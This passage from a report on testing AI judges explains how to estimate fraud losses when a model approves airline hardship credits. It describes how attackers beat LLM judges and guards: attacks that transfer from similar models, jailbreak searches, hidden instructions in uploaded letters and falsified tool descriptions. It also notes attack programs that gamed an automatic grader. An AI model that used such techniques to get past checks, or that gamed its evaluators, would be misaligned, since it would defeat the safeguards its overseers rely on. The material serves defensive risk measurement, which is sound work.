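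An attacker who can't get a copy of the judge can practise on a similar model and hope the attack also works on the judge. Bosco and Srinivasan found that language models with very different internal designs represent harmful requests in much the same way. This makes such transfer plausible, but they did not measure how often an attack on one company's judge would work on another's.

Some attackers succeed without practice. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes attacks on eight models working as agents in business software, across 215 scenarios with up to five attempts each. Of the 1,017 attacks that succeeded, 64.8% worked on the first attempt and 82.0% within two, so a limit of one attempt would have prevented only about a third of them. One commercial guard in the study flagged 13.6% of real harmless items but only 9.8% of the attacks. These attacks targeted agents and not judges, but they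 needed no inside knowledge of the target, and neither did the Instagram attackers who exploited Meta's tool.

### A demanding test but no upper bound

An attacker with white-box access can do everything a less informed attacker can do, and more. A judge that withstands a serious white-box attack has therefore passed a hard test. But the test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Let *A* be that set, let *X* be the set of all possible attacks within the same budget, and let *w* be the share of items on which at least one attack in a set succeeds. Then

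*w*(*A*) ≤ *w*(*X*).

The test measures *w*(*A*), while the company's worst case depends on *w*(*X*). The contest shows how much these can differ. Nasr and colleagues' search program found no successful attack in 31% of the 29 scenarios, while people found one in every scenario. The researchers expect a larger budget to raise the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

A white-box attack may fail only because it was weak. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, so a team that has the weights but tries only these attacks may learn very little. A list of failed attacks on an AI judge cannot give the assurance of a cryptographic proof, which can cover every attacker with a given amount of computing power.

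The same caution applies to newer defences with good results. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that has a language model grade each request on a numerical scale. In the paper's tests, a program that adapts its attacks to the guard never succeeded, and the guard blocked only about 2% of harmless prompts. These results are encouraging, but the tests used existing attack programs, and several of the 12 defences had looked just as good until somebody built an attack for them.

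Measured success rates can also be too high. Some attacking programs learned to get high scores from an automatic grader without achieving the real goal, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. A company that uses one AI model to attack its judge and another to count the successes should also check those successes by hand.

### From harmful content to refunds

Most of these experiments involve either requests for dangerous information or instructions hidden in documents. The hidden instructions are fairly close to the airline's problem. In AgentDojo, an attacker tries to get the agent to make a tool call the user didn't request, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A hospital letter with a hidden line about an authorised credit is the same kind of attack.

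A false hardship story can be identical to a true one, so the customer telling it doesn't have to manipulate the judge. An attacker trying to get harmful content past a guard has to make a harmful request look acceptable. The customer can also change any detail of the story, as long as they still get the credit. A judge applying clause E may therefore be easier to beat than these experiments suggest.

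Some of Young's results fit that concern. The ten guards were wrong 96.8% of the time on harmful requests that looked like ordinary business, and 88.9% of the time on cases near the edge of a policy. On a standard public benchmark, their error rate ranged from 8.9% to 27.8%, depending on the category. The first two figures come from only 28 and 10 prompts, which Young wrote in styles that seemed likely to get past the guards, and none of the prompts was a refund claim. Still, a guard that has learned to recognise obvious harm may be of little use against a plausible request from someone who does not qualify.

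Making the judge stricter has the same drawback as making the detectors stricter. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks didn't look harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many more harmless texts. Zhang and colleagues say that SelfGrader may need a new grading guide and new examples for a substantially different policy, so the airline can't assume that SelfGrader's results would hold for hardship claims.

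Unlike the attackers in these experiments, someone committing refund fraud has to make a profit, which helps the airline. Suppose each claim requires a new booking, the cheapest ticket costs $40, and the attacker needs 46 attempts to find a story the judge accepts, the median for the search against PIGuard with Gemini. The 45 failures cost $1,800. Each later success earns a $100 credit for a $40 ticket, a gain of $60, so the attacker needs 30 successes to recover the money. But if the judge is an open-weight model and the attacker knows its instructions, the attacker can run the 45 failed attempts on their own computer for almost nothing and make a profit from the first credit.

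## How to measure and state the residual risk

The attacker's profit in that example depends on how many attempts it takes to find a story the judge accepts. The airline can estimate that number by paying people to attack its judge. Their success rate means little without a record of what they tried, what they knew and what they counted as a success.

### Testing a judge, step by step

1. Define the violation and its cost. Under clause E, the violation is a goodwill credit for someone whose circumstances don't meet the airline's written examples of hardship, and the cost is the amount of the credit.
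2. Have at least three people label the same past claims separately, and report how often they disagree.
3. From the claims that all of them would refuse, choose ones that the judge normally refuses too.
4. Decide in advance what the attackers know and how many tries they get on each claim.
5. Let them attack the whole system, including every other check between the customer and the credit.
6. Count a claim as lost if any of the tries on it succeeds.
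7. Report how many genuine claims the judge rejects with the same model, instructions and threshold.

The labels come early because a vague clause has no exact miss rate. Suppose three employees label 200 past claims. They agree that the airline should refuse 80 and pay 90, and they split on the other 30. The judge accepts 8 of the 80 bad claims and 12 of the 30 disputed ones. Leaving out the disputed claims gives a miss rate of 8/80, or 10%. If, of the disputed claims, only the 18 the judge refused count as violations, the rate is 8/98, or 8%. If only the 12 it accepted count, the rate is 20/92, or 22%. Testing more claims won't close the gap between 8% and 22%, but clarifying the clause might, for example by ruling on whether unpaid leave is hardship.

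The testers should attack only claims that all three employees would refuse, so that nobody can dismiss a success as a matter of opinion. The judge already refuses 72 of those 80 without any attack, and the testers might pick 50 of the 72. Starting from refused claims separates the effect of the attack from the judge's ordinary mistakes. If the judge accepts a share *m* of bad claims as first written, and attackers get through on a share *a* of the rest, the total share lost is

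*m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*.

With *m* at 10% and *a* at 60%, that comes to 64%.

The right budget for test attacks depends on what the company wants to know. Nasr and colleagues give their test attackers a lot of computing power because they want to find out whether a defence can be broken at all, regardless of cost. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way encryption is. An airline estimating its losses cares about the cost of an attack, since nobody would spend $1,000 on computing to get one $50 credit. But many people can reuse a story that works, so an expensive attack may still be profitable. The airline could test once with the budget it expects attackers to have and again with ten times as much.

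A test that attacks only part of a system can make the system look far safer than it is. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, behind a filter for unnatural-looking text. Their program added text to each of 50 harmful requests and revised it until the model complied. When the program took the filter into account, it succeeded on 88.0% of requests. When it worked on the model alone, only 8.0% of the resulting attacks got through the complete system. The rate also fell, to 9.3%, when the program split text into tokens differently from the real system. A company that made either mistake would have reported about a tenth of the true attack success rate.

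The same report should include false blocks, which are genuine claims the judge rejects, because a judge that refused every claim would let no false ones through. Suppose the airline also runs the judge on 300 genuine claims and it rejects 12 of them, or 4%. If someone makes the judge stricter to stop more attacks, the airline has to measure the false-block rate again.

### An average over attacks or the worst attack on each item

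*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes a design for systems of several agents, in which ordinary code checks structure and a separate layer of models judges meaning. It defines residual risk as an average, the probability that the model layer fails to stop an attack drawn from the threats the company expects. The company chooses the highest probability it will accept, *t*. ElBendary doesn't measure the risk for any real system.

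To calculate such an average, a company has to say how common each kind of attack is. If a share *w*ₖ of attacks are of kind *k*, and the judge misses a share *m*ₖ of that kind, then

average miss rate = Σ *w*ₖ × *m*ₖ.

Suppose 90% of false hardship stories are crude and 10% are carefully built, and the judge misses 2% of the crude ones and 60% of the carefully built ones. Its average miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%, so it passes with *t* set at 10%.

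The weights are the least reliable part of the estimate, because adaptive attackers choose their attacks according to what the judge lets through, so the mix isn't fixed. People whose crude stories fail can look for better ones, and if they all find the careful kind, the miss rate rises to 60% even though the judge hasn't changed.

The alternative is the worst-case share, which counts every item on which at least one attack succeeds, like *w* in the previous section. The two measures can differ widely on the same results. Suppose testers try five styles of story on 50 claims, and each style succeeds on 10 claims. The average miss rate is 20%. If the styles all succeed on the same 10 claims, the worst-case share is also 20%. If each succeeds on a different 10, the worst-case share is 100%, because an attacker who tries all five styles gets a credit on every claim.

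ElBendary argues that when the risk from the judging layer exceeds *t*, no amount of structural checking can make up for it. This is true of the probability of a wrong verdict but not of the loss, which a cap on credits reduces however often the judge is wrong.

### What a small test can rule out

Suppose the testers fail on all 50 claims. The true rate could still be above zero, because 50 claims might by luck include none of the vulnerable ones. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

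(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 50 claims, *p* is 5.8%. For larger tests it is close to 3/*n*, so an airline that wants to state a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 claims without a single success. At an hour per claim, one tester would need well over a year.

Both bounds apply only to the attacks the testers tried. They also require that the claims be a random sample of the kind the airline expects and that success on one be independent of success on another. Fifty rewordings of the same story about a sick mother are not independent, so as evidence they are closer to one claim than to 50.

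### How success grows with the number of tries

A success rate per try is a poor guide to what happens after many tries. The three judges in the table each accept 1% of false claims on a single try.

| Tries on each claim | Every claim has a 1% chance per try | Half have a 2% chance, half have none | One claim in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
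| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 1% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, which assumes the tries are independent. That might be true of a judge whose verdicts vary at random when it rereads the same story. In the last column, the verdicts never vary, so extra tries don't help. A test with one try per claim can't distinguish these judges, so the airline should report the share of claims lost after 1, 10 and 100 tries.

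Real attackers learn from their failures, so the share lost may rise faster than any of these columns shows. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, allowing the program up to 500 rounds of changes instead of 100 raised its success rate from 88.0% to 99.3%. The program began each search with the text it had found for the previous request. Without that head start, its success rate after 100 rounds was 36.0%, so for the airline, one successful story makes the next one easier to find.

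A curve that levels off may only mean the attack program is stuck. Chen and colleagues also tested defences that randomly change the text before checking it. With these defences, the model still refused 62% to 88% of the harmful requests, compared with nearly 0% for most of the other defences they tested. The researchers doubt that the random changes made the system that much safer, because their attacks could add 20 tokens, enough to make a harmful request look like a request to explain why something is dangerous. They think the randomness mostly prevented the attack program from detecting which of its own changes were helping.

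### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in a test. They estimated the probability that a query would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. An airline could do this by giving the judge the same false story 500 times and counting how often the judge accepts it. An ordinary test would probably miss a story that is accepted once in 500 readings, but that story still adds to the risk.

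If story *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of success, the chance that at least one of *n* stories succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If each of 20,000 stories has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a payment, the chance that the airline pays at least one is 86%.

The forecast uses the most dangerous queries in the test. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that about one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, then −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. With invented figures for the hardship judge, it might look like this:

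| Number of stories | Probability of success for the most dangerous story | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

The forecasts are useful but rough. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Within that margin, the 4.6% in the table could be anything from 0.5% to 46%. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The models they tested are now old, and the largest set of queries was at most a thousand times the size of the test.

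The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt, and they say such attackers may behave differently. A forecast from last year's hardship claims therefore can't replace a deliberate attack on the judge. But Jones and colleagues also point out that such an attack may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. The airline could use the forecast for ordinary claims and deliberate attacks for hostile ones, and update the forecast as new claims arrive.

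### Why two judges do not multiply the protection

A second judge seems to offer a cheap way to reduce misses. If each judge misses 10% of false claims and a claim must satisfy both, multiplying the rates suggests that only 1% get through. That is correct only if their mistakes are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose the airline gives both judges the same 1,000 false claims and each misses 100. If 60 of the missed claims are the same, 6% get through, six times the 1% expected from multiplying the two miss rates. Such overlap is likely when the judges run on the same model or learned from similar text, because a story that convinces one will often convince the other. At worst, both miss the same 100 claims, so 10% get through and the second judge adds only cost and false blocks.

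The airline can measure the overlap by running both judges on the same claims and counting those that both accept. This measures the overlap only for ordinary claims. An attacker will look for a story that satisfies both judges, so the testers have to attack the two together to find out what an attacker could do.

### A yearly estimate for clause E

Consider a smaller airline with the same five clauses, a $50 cap on each hardship credit and 200 hostile claims a year. A hostile claim here means one false story, with all the changes the attacker makes to it, so it corresponds to one item in the test. All 200 start as stories that the judge would normally refuse. The testers, working with the knowledge and number of tries that the airline expects attackers to have, got a credit on 30 of the 50 test claims. The expected loss is

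200 × 0.60 × $50 = $6,000 a year.

With only 50 test claims, the 60% is uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a small sample, gives a 95% range of 46% to 72%. That puts the loss between $4,600 and $7,200. Even if the testers had failed on all 50, the airline could have claimed only that the loss was below about $580.

The range allows for luck in the choice of test claims, but not for attackers who are better than the testers at fooling the judge. If every hostile claim succeeded, the loss would be 200 × $50 = $10,000, and the airline can state that figure without knowing anything about the judge.

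Errors on honest claims add to the total. Suppose another 300 customers a year claim in good faith but don't qualify, and the judge accepts 10% of them. Suppose also that a further 1,500 have genuine claims, the judge rejects 4% of those, and each rejection costs $20 in complaints and lost business.

| Type of claim | Claims a year | Judge is wrong | Cost of each error | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
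| Hostile | 200 | 60% | $50 | $6,000 |
| In good faith, but doesn't qualify | 300 | 10% | $50 | $1,500 |
| Genuine | 1,500 | 4% | $20 | $1,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | | | $8,700 |

Hostile claims are a tenth of the total but account for more than two thirds of the loss. If the airline had applied the 10% miss rate to them as well, it would have expected to lose $1,000 to attackers instead of $6,000.

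The cap and the number of hostile claims affect the total more than a modest improvement in the judge would. The next table gives the total expected loss, with the error rates unchanged:

| Cap on each credit | 50 hostile claims | 200 hostile claims | 1,000 hostile claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $2,700 | $4,950 | $16,950 |
| $50 | $4,200 | $8,700 | $32,700 |
| $100 | $7,200 | $16,200 | $64,200 |

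In practice, the number of hostile claims depends on the cap. If an attacker has to buy a $40 ticket to make a claim, a $25 credit isn't worth stealing, a $50 credit makes a profit of $10 and a $100 credit makes a profit of $60. Raising the cap from $50 to $100 will therefore probably more than double the loss to attackers. A lower cap also gives less to the 1,500 customers in real hardship, and the table doesn't count that as a cost.

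The success rate can change with the number of claims. If somebody posts a working story online and 1,000 people copy it, nearly all of them may succeed. The airline would then lose about $50,000 to hostile claims, compared with $30,000 at a 60% success rate.

The airline could record the result of its test like this:

In September 2026, testers attacked the hardship judge with 50 false claims that it normally refuses. They knew its model and instructions and had 100 tries per claim. They got a credit on 30 claims (60%, 95% interval 46% to 72%). With the same settings, the judge rejected 12 of 300 genuine claims (4%). If attackers make 200 claims a year and each credit is capped at $50, the expected annual loss is $6,000 and the maximum is $10,000. More hostile claims would raise both figures, and better attacks would raise the expected loss.

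### Testing every possible input

A company can make a much stronger statement if there are few enough inputs to test them all. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, did this for software that hides dangerous tools from an agent unless its task requires them and somebody has authorised their use. The software relies on a description of what each tool does, what it needs, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. An attacker who falsifies the description can make a dangerous tool appear without having to persuade the agent.

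Iyer and Babu built ContractGuard to prevent this. It checks who signed each description, compares the contents with a trusted copy, and ignores any effect of a tool that the description doesn't mention. They then listed every way their simulated attacker could tamper with a tool, such as lowering its risk label or removing the authorisation requirement. Combining these changes gives 256 possible attacks per tool, or 2,048 for the eight dangerous tools.

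With all three checks on, none of the attacks succeeded. The search tried all 256 attacks on seven of the tools and stopped early on the eighth, which the agent was allowed to use for its task anyway. With only some of the checks on, the search soon found a successful attack on each of the seven. It also exposed a mistake in an earlier version of ContractGuard that let an attacker defeat it by keeping a trusted signature and deleting the authorisation requirement.

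Iyer and Babu also tried two of the attacks on six commercial and open-weight models, with 24 trials of each attack per model, and none succeeded with ContractGuard on. By themselves, 24 independent failures would leave an upper bound of about 12% on an attack's success rate. The exhaustive search has no sampling error, but its guarantee holds only for the attacks it covers and only while the trusted copy is safe. ContractGuard also checks a tool's effects after the tool has run, so it can't take back an email that a faulty tool has sent.

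This result concerns a mechanical check on tools. Nobody can test an AI judge the same way, because there are far too many possible hardship stories, but the airline can still exhaustively test the code around the judge. Suppose the code pays a credit only if the customer has authenticated, has had no other credit this year, is asking for no more than the cap, will be paid into her own account, and has the judge's approval. These five yes-or-no conditions have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and exactly one should lead to a payment. If the code passes all 32 tests, the judge's approval alone is never enough for a payment, provided that the facts behind the other four conditions are correct.

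### Guarantees against small changes to a text

Some methods can guarantee that an AI judge's verdict will withstand every attack that changes a text by less than a set amount. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, erase-and-check, which protects a harmful-request filter against attackers who add text to confuse it.

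Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The software runs a filter on the full text, then deletes the last token and runs the filter again, until it has deleted 20. One of the versions checked must be the original request, so if the filter recognises the original as harmful, the software blocks the request whatever the attacker added. The software therefore catches at least as large a share of attacked requests as the filter catches of unaltered harmful ones, and this minimum can be measured without running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, the minimum was 92%, measured on 520 harmful requests. The software also passed 97% of harmless requests.

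The check costs much more if the attacker can add text anywhere in the letter, not just at the end. At one cent per verdict, checking for up to 20 added tokens at the end of a hospital letter takes 21 verdicts and costs 21 cents. Checking for a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 300-token letter would take about 5,800 verdicts and cost $58, more than the $50 credit. Scattered additions are even harder to check for. Even with a small, fast filter, allowing for up to six scattered tokens increased the average time per request from a hundredth of a second to 28 seconds.

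Erase-and-check also assumes that deleting part of a harmless text leaves it harmless, which isn't true for clause E. If a genuine claim ends with "because my mother is in hospital", deleting those words leaves a request for money with no reason. The judge would rightly refuse the shortened version, and the software would then block the genuine claim. The method is better suited to a separate filter that looks for hidden instructions in uploaded letters.

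Later methods also cover replaced words. One of those that Chen and colleagues analyse hides each token at random with probability *β*, asks the detector for a verdict on what remains, and repeats this many times. If an attacker changes *d* tokens, the chance that all of them are hidden is *β*ᵈ, and in that case the detector sees the same text as it would have without the attack. If the detector flags a share *p* of the partly hidden copies of the original, it must flag at least

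*p* − (1 − *β*ᵈ)

of the copies of the altered text. Suppose the software hides 90% of the tokens, the detector still flags 99% of the copies, and a text counts as harmful if it flags at least half. The guarantee then covers up to six changed tokens. But few judges could assess a hardship story from a tenth of its words, and hiding only half of them would leave no guarantee against even one change.

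The guarantees achieved in practice are correspondingly small. Chen and colleagues used a related method that replaces tokens at random, and could guarantee the verdicts of a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of about two changed tokens. The average was 6.4 for a detector based on Llama 3 8B and an attacker who can change only a section at the end.

Such a guarantee sets an upper limit on the share of items that are vulnerable, and an attack test sets a lower limit. If testers break 30 of 50 items using small changes and a guarantee shows that 5 others are safe from such changes, then between 60% and 90% of the items are vulnerable to them.

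Some guarantees also depend on assumptions about how attacks work. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on the results. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, under which the attack may still succeed with some small probability.

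None of these guarantees applies when the attacker rewrites the whole text, as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026). They tested several such defences on 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language, and erasing more of the text did not change how often the prompts succeeded. Someone inventing a hardship story chooses every word of it, so for clause E the airline has to rely on attack tests and a cap.

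### Who accepts the remaining risk

The person who is responsible for the airline's goodwill budget and can change the cap or close the scheme has to decide whether an expected loss of $8,700 a year is acceptable. The engineers who built the judge can supply the estimate. The budget holder should also set the conditions for a new test, such as a change of model, a leak of the judge's instructions or more than 200 suspected hostile claims in a year.

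Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a decision of this kind for high-risk AI systems. The provider must reduce the system's risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that it has set in advance. The Act doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable.

Article 9 probably doesn't apply to the airline's assistant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, but not airline refunds. The article also concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it doesn't cover a company's own losses from fraud. A bank whose agent helps decide who gets a loan would have to consider applicants the agent wrongly rejects, even if those mistakes cost the bank nothing.

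The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including credit decisions, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.
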